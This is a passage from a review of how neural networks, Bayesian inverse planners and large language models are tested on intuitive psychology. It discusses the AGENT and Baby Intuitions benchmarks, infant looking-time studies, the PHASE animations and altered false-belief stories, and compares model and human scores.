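| Preferred object easier | 100% | 100% |

When the less-liked object was behind the harder obstacle, the network made no mistakes. When the obstacles were the same, so that only the agent's preference could determine the answer, it scored 57 per cent, little better than chance. There were 480 pairs of test videos, or about 37 of each type if they were divided equally, and a score of 57 per cent on 37 pairs could easily be luck.

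Shu and colleagues attribute this to ToMnet-G having learned that agents avoid obstacles that take effort to cross. That expectation is true and often useful, but these trials test a different principle. A rule that picked the easier object, and guessed when neither was easier, would average 75 per cent over the four types, compared with 81 per cent for ToMnet-G.

The 67 per cent is perhaps the most informative of the four results. In those trials the agent had gone over the harder obstacle to get the object it liked, although it could have had the other one with less effort. As with the orange on the high shelf, this is the best evidence of preference an observer could have, and the network made little use of it.

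The overall score of 90 per cent does not show this. If every type counts equally, ToMnet-G must have averaged about 94 per cent on the nine types outside this scenario, which offsets two very weak scores.

AGENT could have tested for the shortcut more directly. None of its trial types makes the preferred object harder to reach at test, so a rule that favours easy objects sometimes cannot choose between the objects but is never wrong. A better trial would first show the agent climbing a high wall for a cone while a ball lay within easy reach. At test, the cone would be across a chasm that took about as much effort to cross, and the ball would again be easy to get. An observer who had inferred the agent's rewards should expect it to cross, while one who had learned that agents avoid obstacles that take a lot of effort would confidently expect it not to.

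Shu and colleagues also examined whether the same types were hard for the models and for people. Across the 13 types, BIPaCK's accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, and ToMnet-G's had a correlation of 0.06. With so few types, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0 to 0.84 for BIPaCK and from −0.51 to 0.59 for ToMnet-G. BIPaCK may well resemble people more closely than ToMnet-G does, but the intervals overlap a good deal, so this comparison is weak evidence for it.

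### What BIPaCK had from the start

These results don't by themselves show that learning fails, because the two models had very different starting points. BIPaCK's designers gave it a planner, the assumption that agents' goals are objects, and a working physics engine, which together cover most of the principles that AGENT tests. BIPaCK only had to estimate a few quantities for each agent. The expected videos also show, by definition, agents that act efficiently and consistently, so BIPaCK's assumptions were true of every agent it was given.

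ToMnet-G had to learn the same principles from 1,920 trials, about 150 of each type, whereas the original ToMnet needed 32 million samples. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a sample may be a single move and an AGENT trial contains many, but the gap is still very large. A ten-month-old infant, by contrast, has spent much of its life watching people reach, carry and climb.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network trained from scratch will not learn these principles from a small set of examples, even when it is given the true layout of every scene. It doesn't show what a network could learn from far more varied experience. Shu and colleagues allow for such learning when they conclude that a model "must acquire or have built-in representations of how agents plan".

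The experiment also doesn't show which of BIPaCK's advantages mattered most. Finding out would require removing them one at a time, for example by keeping the planner but removing the physics.

### Planning with and without physics

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), with Shu as senior author, made this comparison on a different task in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. Their 500 animations, called PHASE, show two trapezoids moving around a flat space with walls, loose circles and a coloured square in each corner. The trapezoids differ in size and strength. Each has one of 36 possible goals, such as taking the blue circle to the red square, keeping it away from that square or catching the other trapezoid. They may help, ignore or hinder each other, or compete for the same circle.

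The researchers asked 200 people to judge the goals in 100 of these animations, and to say whether the relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial. People judged 78 per cent of the goals and 89 per cent of the relationships correctly, and they agreed closely with one another.

The model with both parts is called SIMPLE. It guesses the agents' goals, relationship and strengths, then simulates the scene with a planner and a physics engine. It measures how far the simulated paths stray from the real ones, revises its guess using the stretches where the mismatch is large, and runs the simulation again. Its answers had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgements of goals and 0.78 with their judgements of relationships. The correlations for all the other models were below 0.6.

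One of those was an inverse planner without physics, which reduces each moment to a list of facts, such as that the red trapezoid is touching the blue circle or is close to the green square. When the two agents had nothing to do with each other, it was good at recognizing that their relationship was neutral, but it got only 35 per cent of their goals right in those same animations. An observer can't work out from such a list whether a trapezoid is strong enough to push a circle to where it seems to be heading. So planning was of limited use here without accurate information about what the agent could physically do, and the same may be true of BIPaCK.

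The comparison also included two learned models. SocialGNN, a graph network, was trained on a few hundred of the animations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model from 2025 that can process video, was not trained on them but was given a written description of the scene and the full list of goals. Both did poorly on the competitions, in which the two agents often hold the same circle and pull in different directions. SocialGNN got none of these relationships right. Two agents moving together with a circle between them look much like two agents carrying it, and the network frequently classified the contest as teamwork.

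The inverse planner, SIMPLE, also had trouble with competitions. It identified 59 per cent of the goals in them, compared with 76 per cent for people, and tended to infer that one agent was only trying to thwart the other. It also had help from a small network trained on PHASE, which estimated strength, and from a simulator that seems to be much the same as the one that produced the animations.

PHASE does not withhold any type of scene from training, so it doesn't test transfer as AGENT does, except for Gemini, for which all the animations were new. The paper that introduced SIMPLE does not claim that people run dozens of full simulations in the second or two it takes to recognize a chase. It suggests that a fast network could learn to reproduce the planner's conclusions, and describes this as planned work. Such a network would learn from a planner but would not run one when interpreting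 a scene.

### Larger models

No one seems to have published AGENT scores for the large video and multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. Such scores would be useful because these models have the broad training that ToMnet-G lacked. The obvious experiment would be to train one a little further on 12 of the 13 types and test it on the last.

Some evidence suggests that a network can learn the physical half of the problem. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measures surprise much as AGENT does, by comparing a network's prediction errors on possible and impossible events. The paper reports that a network trained to predict what comes next in ordinary videos learned to distinguish the two without a built-in physics engine. This weakens the case for supplying BIPaCK's physics by hand, but it doesn't extend to goals or preferences, which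 the tests leave out.

Scores of this kind can also mislead. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) examined where and when prediction error arose in networks of the same family. Sometimes the total error was higher for the impossible video even though the error did not rise where and when the impossible event occurred, and sometimes the total hid a rise that did occur there. AGENT's accuracy is also based on a total, the distance between two whole paths, so a model could rank a pair of videos correctly because of an irrelevant part of the route.

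Video generators offer another way to test expectations, because continuing a scene requires generating what the agent does next. *SVBench* (2025) gives them situations drawn from developmental and social psychology, including goal-directed action, and finds their social reasoning limited. *MindWorldBench* (2026) leaves the action out of the prompt, so the generator must infer a character's behaviour from the character's beliefs and desires. It concludes that current generators simulate the physical consequences of actions well but cannot represent why anyone would take those actions.

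Of the tasks large models have attempted, the astronaut task is the closest to AGENT's cost-reward scenario. An observer sees an astronaut's path and judges how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) gave this task to GPT-4V and four other early models in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*. No model's answers were more than weakly related to people's, and two models gave the same rating every time for one kind of question. Poor visual perception was part of the problem, as most of the models could not reliably count the packages.

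Progress since then has been fast but uneven. In the LIRAS tests by Ying and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgements of the terrains had a correlation of −0.17 with people's. The model o3, released less than a year later, mostly agreed with people about the terrains but not about the packages. The confidence intervals for its two correlations do not overlap (0.69 to 0.88 for the terrains, 0.12 to 0.49 for the packages), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. ToMnet-G was also good at judging which routes agents avoid and poor at judging what they want. Rewards are harder to infer because the observer has to work out how difficult a route is for the agent before judging what would have made it worth taking. Two very different models are too few to establish a pattern, but a test of newer models should score these two kinds of judgement separately.

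## Whether models are surprised by what surprises infants and adults

Shu and colleagues took AGENT's scenes from infant studies but compared their models only with adults. A model could do well on such tests, and its predictions could still differ from an infant's. Checking this requires showing infants and models the same videos, and Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed the tests in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* for this purpose.

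### Six tasks for infants and machines

The videos show simple shapes without eyes or limbs moving among walls on a flat grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials followed by one of two endings. As in the infant studies, the unexpected ending usually looks more familiar than the expected one.

| Task | Familiarization | Expected ending | Unexpected ending |
|---|---|---|---|
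| Goal-directed | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | The objects have swapped places, and the agent follows its object | The agent goes to the old place and the other object |
| Multi-agent | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | As above | Walls enclose the usual object, and the agent goes to the other | Both objects are within reach, and the agent goes to the other |
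| Efficient agent | The agent goes round a wall to an object | The wall has gone or moved, and the agent takes an efficient path | The agent takes an inefficient path |
| Inefficient agent | One agent goes round a wall, and another takes the same path with no wall there | The agent that was always inefficient takes an inefficient path | The agent that used to be efficient takes an inefficient path |
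| Instrumental action | The agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object | The barrier is no longer in the way, and the agent goes straight to the object | The agent still goes to the key |

Gandhi and colleagues also supplied 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings, and made the training tasks different from the tests. In one training task, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In another, it chooses between two objects right beside it. To pass the goal-directed test, a network has to combine what it learned from both tasks and predict which of two distant objects the agent will cross the grid to reach.

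They tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predict the agent's next move, and the third predicts the next frame of the video. A network's surprise is its largest prediction error during the ending. As in AGENT, the score is the share of pairs in which the unexpected ending produces more surprise than the expected one, and chance is 50 per cent.

All three networks scored above 92 per cent with efficient agents. On the goal-directed task they scored 26, 48 and 48 per cent. The network that scored 26 per cent had learned that agents return to the same place, which is wrong once the objects have swapped places. The two that scored 48 per cent, which is about chance, predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. ToMnet-G's preference for easy objects in AGENT was a similar mistake.

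The networks also did well on some of the trials with a key for the wrong reason. They scored about 99 per cent when the barrier was gone, but only 47 to 63 per cent when they had to distinguish a barrier that made the key necessary from one that did not. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the networks expected agents to head straight for the object.

### What 11-month-olds expected

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The last frame stayed on the screen for up to a minute, or until the infant looked away for two seconds. The experimenter timing the looking did not know which ending was playing, and the parents kept their eyes closed. A first experiment with 26 infants covered two of the tasks. The main experiment covered all six, with 58 infants and 288 sessions, and the researchers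 registered their analysis in advance.

In the main experiment, infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two tasks. They were surprised when the agent went to a new object (p = .049) and when an efficient agent took an inefficient path (p = .008). The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants looked equally long at both endings, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below .05. Looking times did not differ significantly in the other four tasks.

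The result for goals is weak on its own. If infants had no expectations, six independent tests would produce at least one p value below .05 about a quarter of the time. But the first experiment showed the same effect (p = .040), and Woodward found it with hands and toys, so it is probably real. The result for efficiency is stronger and also repeats the first experiment.

The other four results don't show that infants lack these expectations, because earlier studies with different displays found most of them in infants. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending. Infants looked slightly longer at that ending (p = .071), perhaps because the agent was new. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls changed between familiarization and test, and infants may have thought they were looking at a different place. The key was also unfamiliar. In earlier studies, infants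 who understood tools had either watched someone perform a familiar action, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or handled the tool themselves first.

The inefficient-agent task is harder to interpret. Infants saw a different version from the one in the table. An agent that had always taken roundabout paths now took either an efficient or an inefficient one, to test whether infants expected it to become efficient. They looked slightly longer when it took the inefficient path, but the difference was not significant (p = .119). Their response also did not differ significantly from their response to the efficient agent (p = .484).

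When Stojnić and colleagues compare infants with the networks, they nevertheless write that infants "did attribute rational action to previously inefficient agents". The data don't establish this, because failing to find a difference between two responses doesn't show that they are the same, particularly when only one is significant. Infants may expect every agent to be efficient, only some infants may expect this, or infants may expect nothing of an agent that has been inefficient. Earlier studies don't settle the question. Infants in Gergely's control group had no expectation about a circle that had always jumped for no reason, whereas Liu and Spelke found that infants did expect efficiency from such an agent when a new obstacle appeared. Earlier in their paper, Stojnić and colleagues suggest that their changes to the walls may have prompted this expectation only weakly.

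### How far the networks were from the infants

Infants and networks differed most clearly on the goal-directed task. Infants expected the agent to follow its object, while one network predicted that it would return to the old place and the other two predicted neither more strongly. Infants also expected efficient agents to stay efficient, and all three networks predicted this even more strongly.

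Stojnić and colleagues also calculated an overall distance between each network and the infants. They put looking times and prediction errors on a common scale by standardizing them within each task. For each task k, they then compared the average score z for the unexpected ending:

distance = √[ (1/6) × Σ (z_network,k − z_infants,k)² ]

The three networks' distances from the infants were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. An imaginary observer with no expectations, which scored zero on every task because neither ending surprised it more than the other, was closer than all three, at 0.143.

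This result is less damning than it seems, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and it penalizes strong expectations even when they are right. For an observer that always scores zero, the formula measures only how far the infants' scores are from zero. Those scores were small, as one would expect, since infants' looking varies for many reasons.

Suppose infants scored 0.2 on two tasks and 0 on the other four. The observer with no expectations would be about 0.12 away from the infants. A network that scored 0.7 on the same two tasks and 0 on the rest would be about 0.29 away, even though it had the same expectations as the infants. The comparison therefore shows that the networks' scores were numerically unlike the infants', but not that a network without expectations would be a better model of an infant. The goal-directed task is better evidence because the networks and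 infants had different expectations on it.

### A planner that passes almost everything

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the principles into its model, HBToM. HBToM is an inverse planner that also learns about each agent over the eight familiarization trials. For every agent, it starts with a prior over which object the agent prefers and another over how efficiently the agent moves.

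At first, the model treats both objects as equally likely goals. If an agent has gone to one of them in n out of N trials, the probability that it will do so again is

(n + 1) / (N + 2)

After an agent visits the same object in all eight trials, the model assigns a probability of 9/10 to that object being the agent's goal. The model keeps each agent's preferences separate by starting every new agent at 1/2. If walls enclose the preferred object, the model removes it from the possible goals and gives all the probability to the other object.

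HBToM's prior over efficiency covers five values of β, the efficiency parameter in the softmax rule, which produce behavior ranging from erratic to fairly direct. If an agent wanders in all eight trials, the low values become more probable, and another roundabout path is no longer surprising.

At test, HBToM measures three kinds of surprise:

- how far its beliefs about the agent's goal shift during the trial
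- how far its beliefs about the agent's efficiency shift
- how improbable the agent's most unlikely movement was, given everything the model had seen before

The first two use the same measure, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the agent goes to its usual object, the probability of that goal rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, so the measure is about 0.1. If the agent goes to the other object, the measure is about 0.9. For a new agent, it is about 0.5 whichever object the agent goes to.

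The model then converts each kind of surprise into a plausibility between 0 and 1. With the weights Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose, these three shifts become plausibilities of about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.51. The model multiplies the plausibilities for the three kinds of surprise to get the final rating, so a large surprise of any one kind makes the ending implausible.

The table compares HBToM with the infants and the three networks. It also includes a later network trained on the same episodes, the video transformer from *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023).

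| Task | Infants looked longer at | Three networks | Video transformer | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Unexpected ending | 26.3–48.3% | 82.1% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | Neither | 48.2–50.3% | 49.1% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | Neither | 74.0–81.6% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient agent | Unexpected ending | 95.3–99.5% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Inefficient agent | Neither (different endings) | 50.1–73.8% | 29.5% | 96.6% |
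| Instrumental action | Neither | 67.0–79.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% |

HBToM's designers gave it a lot of help. They supplied the positions of the agents, objects and walls in data files, so it did not have to extract them from the videos. They also wrote the rules of the grid, including what a key does, and the step that rules out enclosed objects. Finally, they tuned its ratings on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible endings, which were absent from the networks' training data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that first inferred the positions from three-dimensional images did about as well on a related set of tests.

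HBToM's high scores show that priors over preference and efficiency, together with a planner and the rules of the grid, are enough to pass these tasks, but they don't show that the model resembles an infant. On the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal and instrumental-action tasks, HBToM almost always assigned more surprise to the unexpected ending, while the infants as a group showed no such difference. A model that reproduced the infants' behaviour exactly would score much worse than HBToM.

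A benchmark score therefore measures agreement with the answers the designers chose, based mostly on earlier infant studies. If those studies are right and the new videos failed to bring out what infants know, HBToM may still be a good model of what infants can do. If infants' understanding depends more on the setting than the earlier studies suggest, HBToM generalizes where infants do not. Better infant experiments could help decide between these explanations, for example by putting the new agent in both endings, or by making the objects change colour when the agent uses the key, a cue that has helped infants understand unfamiliar actions in other studies.

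### Better scores from learned models

The video transformer has no planner or built-in list of goals. It learns from the training videos to predict the agent's next position and the next frame. To keep the computation manageable, it processes only the three patches of each frame that changed most since the previous one. It scored 82.1 per cent on the goal-directed task, far above the earlier networks, so a network can learn from these videos to predict that agents will pursue objects rather than places.

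Hein and Diepold then examined the network's mistakes. In 47 per cent of cases in the instrumental-action task, the network at least partly predicted that the agent would reach the key in its first step, even though the key was usually far away. In training, the key had always been right next to the agent. The network also often predicted that the barrier would disappear towards the end of the trial even though nobody had used the key, probably because the barrier had always disappeared by then in the training videos. The network's score of 92.6 per cent on this task therefore doesn't mean that it understood what the key was for.

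The network also had trouble tracking which agent was which. When a new agent appeared in the multi-agent task, the network drew the familiar agent instead in 27.9 per cent of cases. On the goal-directed task, the network did almost as well after one familiarization trial as after eight. HBToM's confidence, by contrast, would rise from 2/3 after one visit to 9/10 after eight.

The model's score of 29.5 per cent on the inefficient-agent task looks like its worst failure. It was usually more surprised by the agent that had always been inefficient. Hein and Diepold point out that if infants expect every agent to be efficient, the model's response is closer to theirs than the benchmark's answer is. But that interpretation relies on the weak evidence from Stojnić and colleagues. Hein and Diepold also offer a simpler explanation for the extra surprise, that the training videos contained no inefficient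 agents.

A model's score also depends on how researchers calculate surprise. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest prediction error in each ending because it gave their networks better scores than the average error did. Hein and Diepold found that the average worked better for most tasks. On instrumental actions, their network scored 92.6 per cent with the average and 84.7 per cent with the largest error. Nobody knows which measure is closer to an infant's looking time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

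Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, later combined a graph network with a transformer and reported the best results at the time on three of the benchmark's five main tasks. Unlike the video transformer, their model could link preferences to particular agents.

In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) added eight tasks about social behaviour and beliefs, and tested a transformer that predicts the next frame. In the belief tasks, a second agent moves an object to another room while the first agent is either watching or away. The network scored 97.5 per cent when the first agent had watched and 2.4 per cent when it had been away. It almost always predicted that the first agent would go to the object's actual location, so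 it gave no sign of tracking what that agent had seen. Testing only the trials in which the first agent watched would have made the network appear to understand belief very well.

The same network scored 60.7 per cent on tasks in which an agent should approach another that had helped it, and 58.3 per cent on tasks in which it should avoid one that had hindered it. Li and colleagues did not test infants on their videos, so these scores also measure agreement with earlier studies.

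### Adults, animals and suitcases

Adults are easier to compare with machines because they can say what they expect. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) gave 200 adults a version of Woodward's test in which each watched one short video. In half the videos, a person or animal walked to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed something lifeless, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose the more likely next picture. A person or animal should go to the same object in its new place, while a ball that gets the same push should end up on the same side as before.

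Treger and Ullman later gave the same videos to eight models that process images and text. The table shows how often people and models made the right choice out of 100.

| Observer | Person or animal follows the object | Lifeless thing goes to the same side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
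| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |

The best measure here of whether an observer distinguishes agents from objects is how much more often it chooses the familiar object when the mover is alive than when it is lifeless. Either score alone can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for lifeless things, but it also expected people and animals to return to the same side in 63 of 100 videos. The difference is 75 − 19 = 56 percentage points for human observers, 73 for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 42 for GPT-5.2 and 31 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the other four models it is between −12 and 3, so they made essentially no distinction.

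By early 2026, some general-purpose models that had not been trained on the task made this distinction about as well as adults. This is a large change from the small networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested. But the pendulum appears only in the videos of lifeless things, so a model could use it to choose its answer. Testing the models on a video in which a pendulum stands beside a walking dog without touching it would help rule this out. The models may also have been trained on descriptions of Woodward's experiment.

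Treger and Ullman also trained two copies of a smaller system on sequences of icons. One copy also received a label marking each mover as animate or inanimate, with no indication of what the label meant. After training on 320 examples, the copy with the label was right every time, while the copy without it was right about 80 per cent of the time. The label helps so much partly because it identifies which of two rules applies.

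A further experiment was fairer, because both copies' inputs showed whether the mover had started moving by itself. The copy that first learned to classify movers as animate or inanimate then made almost perfect predictions. The copy that learned everything at once reached about 60 per cent with a similar number of examples, and 85 per cent with the largest training set. The first copy still had an advantage, because its initial training included labels for which movers were animate. The result suggests that a network can learn a principle without a built-in planner, and much more easily if it already has the right concepts.

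### Helping, hindering and building with blocks

A choice between two pictures shows which outcome an observer expects but not how strongly. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used graded ratings in a task about helping and hindering. In 24 pictures of a small grid, a red agent has ten steps to reach a star, and a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes out of the red agent's path or into it. Adults had rated each picture on a scale from 0 ("definitely hinder") to 100 ("definitely help").

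The researchers measured how well the ratings of one observer, human or model, predicted those of people in general. Individual people agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.93. The best model, a small one called Otter, reached only 0.19. Claude 3 scored −0.25, so it tended to rate as helping what people rated as hindering. People and models also judged whether the red agent would have reached the star if the blue one had not been there. The coefficient was 0.83 for people, 0.15 for GPT-4V and 0.17 for Claude 3.

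These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and poor vision limited their performance here, as it did in the astronaut task. They could not reliably count the boxes, even though there were never more than three. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the models would have interpreted the agents' intentions if they had seen the scene properly, and none about the models of late 2026.

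The November 2026 study *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* compares people's judgements with those of a planning model and of GPT-5, a model from 2025. Sixty adults inferred what someone meant to build from blocks and judged whether the builder had used one hand or two. Another 60 judged how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. The planning model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the first group's judgements and at 0.91 with the second group's. The planning model matched people better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 received detailed written instructions and a few practice questions.

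Much of the planning model's success came from simulating physics. People rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than stone ones of the same shape, presumably because lighter platforms topple more easily. The full model reproduced this difference, but a version without simulated gravity did not. This fits SIMPLE's results on the PHASE animations.

The study also recorded how long people took to answer, which gives a little evidence about how they reach their judgements. They answered faster when the model favoured one option more clearly, with correlations of −0.54 for goals and actions and −0.59 for the number of hands. The model predicted these times better than people's own confidence ratings did. But many methods of reasoning would take longer when the options are close, and the researchers, like Baker and colleagues, do not claim to describe the steps people take.

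## Whether language models still answer correctly when the story is changed

Researchers usually test language models with short stories about a character who may be mistaken. To check for shortcuts, they change a few words so that the right answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's changes

The dispute began in early 2023, when Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 two classic kinds of false-belief task. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 100 per cent probability to "popcorn" as the completion of a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and 99 per cent to "chocolate" for a sentence about what she believes is in it. In the other task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model gave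 a 98 per cent probability to John thinking that the cat is in the basket.

Ullman, who quotes these figures, made small changes to what the characters could know. The table shows what GPT-3.5 then said they believed.

| Change to the story | Belief that fits what the character knows | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | Neither food in particular | Chocolate, 98% |
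| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | New place | Old place, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | New place | Old place, 97% |
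| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | Old place, 99% |

Ullman chose these examples by hand, and the model did not fail every question about them. When the bag was transparent and Sam was delighted to find it, GPT-3.5 gave popcorn a probability of 58 per cent as the food she loves. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported a failure on this question, but he later traced it to an extra space before one of the sentences, which had made chocolate the more likely answer. A single answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence either way.

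### One story in two versions

Suppose a model has learned a template from many stories about wrong labels: when someone new reads the label, they believe what it says. The table follows the popcorn story line by line, with the answer this template gives and what Sam believes at each point. The two versions differ only in whether she can see into the bag. (Ullman mentions the clear plastic earlier in the story, but this makes no difference to what Sam knows at the end.)

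| Line | Template's answer | Sam's belief, original | Sam's belief, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is full of popcorn | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| The label says "chocolate" | Chocolate | None yet | None yet |
| Sam finds the bag, which is new to her | Chocolate | None yet | None yet |
| Original: she can't see inside. Altered: the bag is clear plastic | Chocolate | None yet | It contains popcorn |
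| She reads the label | Chocolate | It contains chocolate | It contains popcorn and has the wrong label |

Following the template and tracking the character's beliefs lead to the same answer for the original story but different answers for the altered one. GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" to both stories, as the template predicts. Ullman also noticed that the model's answer depended heavily on whether the character read the label at the end of the story.

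The altered story is not a good test by itself, though, because its right answer is also the truth about the bag. A model that ignored Sam and reported the facts would pass. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites a rule that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020, that a valid test needs a character whose mental state differs from the test-taker's own. The story with the transparent bag breaks this rule. Both stories are needed because a model that follows the template fails the altered one, a model that reports the facts fails the original, and a model that tracks Sam's beliefs passes both.

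### What GPT-4 missed about transparent containers

Kosinski's first stories all involved false beliefs, so a model could have passed them by following a template. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) added stories with accurate labels and up to four of Ullman's changes for each original story, making 183 questions in all. On the stories with transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8 per cent of questions correctly. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the models tended to choose the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models on six kinds of social task. On several tasks, the best model did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer.

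Kosinski published a new version of his study in 2024. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for it, so that the models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. The study also included control stories to rule out the possibility that the models were following simple rules of thumb. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcomed the controls but wanted more, for example to rule out learned associations between words. They point out that researchers who study animals build their case by excluding simpler explanations one after another.

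In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out which step the models were missing. They took 14 stories with transparent containers and added one piece of information at a time. Each model answered every version 20 times.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
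| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | – | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the models' errors come mostly from poor knowledge of the physical world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. They argue that a language model has never seen a transparent bag, so it has more trouble inferring that a person can see what is inside one.

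The results only partly support this interpretation. GPT-4's score did not change when the story said that anyone could see inside the container, although it should have risen if the model's only problem had been not knowing what transparent containers are like. The score improved most when the story said that the character recognized the contents. GPT-4 was therefore missing the step from seeing something to knowing what it is, which Pi and colleagues regard as a crucial part of theory of mind. Ullman points out that young children already understand when someone can see into a container.

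The sentence about recognizing the contents also nearly gives away the answer. But a model that always chose the label would have ignored that sentence, so GPT-4 was not relying on a template alone. It could use a belief that the story more or less stated, but it often failed to infer one from what the character could see.

### People fail some of these stories too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed half of the variations. The GPT models also did poorly, as in the earlier studies.

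People also got half of the altered stories wrong, which weakens the argument from failure. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, one wrong answer favoured the shortcut over the principle by 19 to 1. If a model that held the principle failed as often as people did, the odds would fall to less than 2 to 1 (0.95 / 0.5). Sahin and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether this kind of fragility distinguishes models from people.

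People and models may fail for different reasons. A person may skim a familiar story and miss the word "transparent", but would probably see the mistake if someone pointed it out. Strachan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the errors came from following a familiar script or from overlooking a physical fact, because the altered stories change both what the character knows and the objects around the character.

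The main study compared three models with 250 people on five kinds of test. People and models all scored near the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones written for the study. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and a set of stories about misdirection and other complex motives. Keller and Eisenmann report the objection that GPT-4 had probably trained on the published tests. The new false-belief stories partly answer this objection, but GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a separate benchmark written from scratch in 2024.

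GPT-4 did worse than people only on stories about a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 typically replied that the story did not say. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly, which suggests that it had made the right inference earlier but had not stated it.

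Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, scored better than people on the faux pas test. The right answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that tended to assume ignorance would do well. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B had scored well for this reason.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Hand-written changes can show that a model fails, but not how easy such failures are to find. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automates the search with a program called ExploreToM. The program builds stories from basic actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. After each action, it updates its record of where everything is, what each character believes and what they think the others believe. Some actions have a secret witness, and sometimes a person in the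 room is distracted and misses what happens. The program produces questions and answers from this record, without using a language model. People answered 100 of the questions by hand, and 99 per cent of their answers matched the program's.

The program extends unfinished stories three actions at a time. It uses A\*, a standard search method, to find those with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

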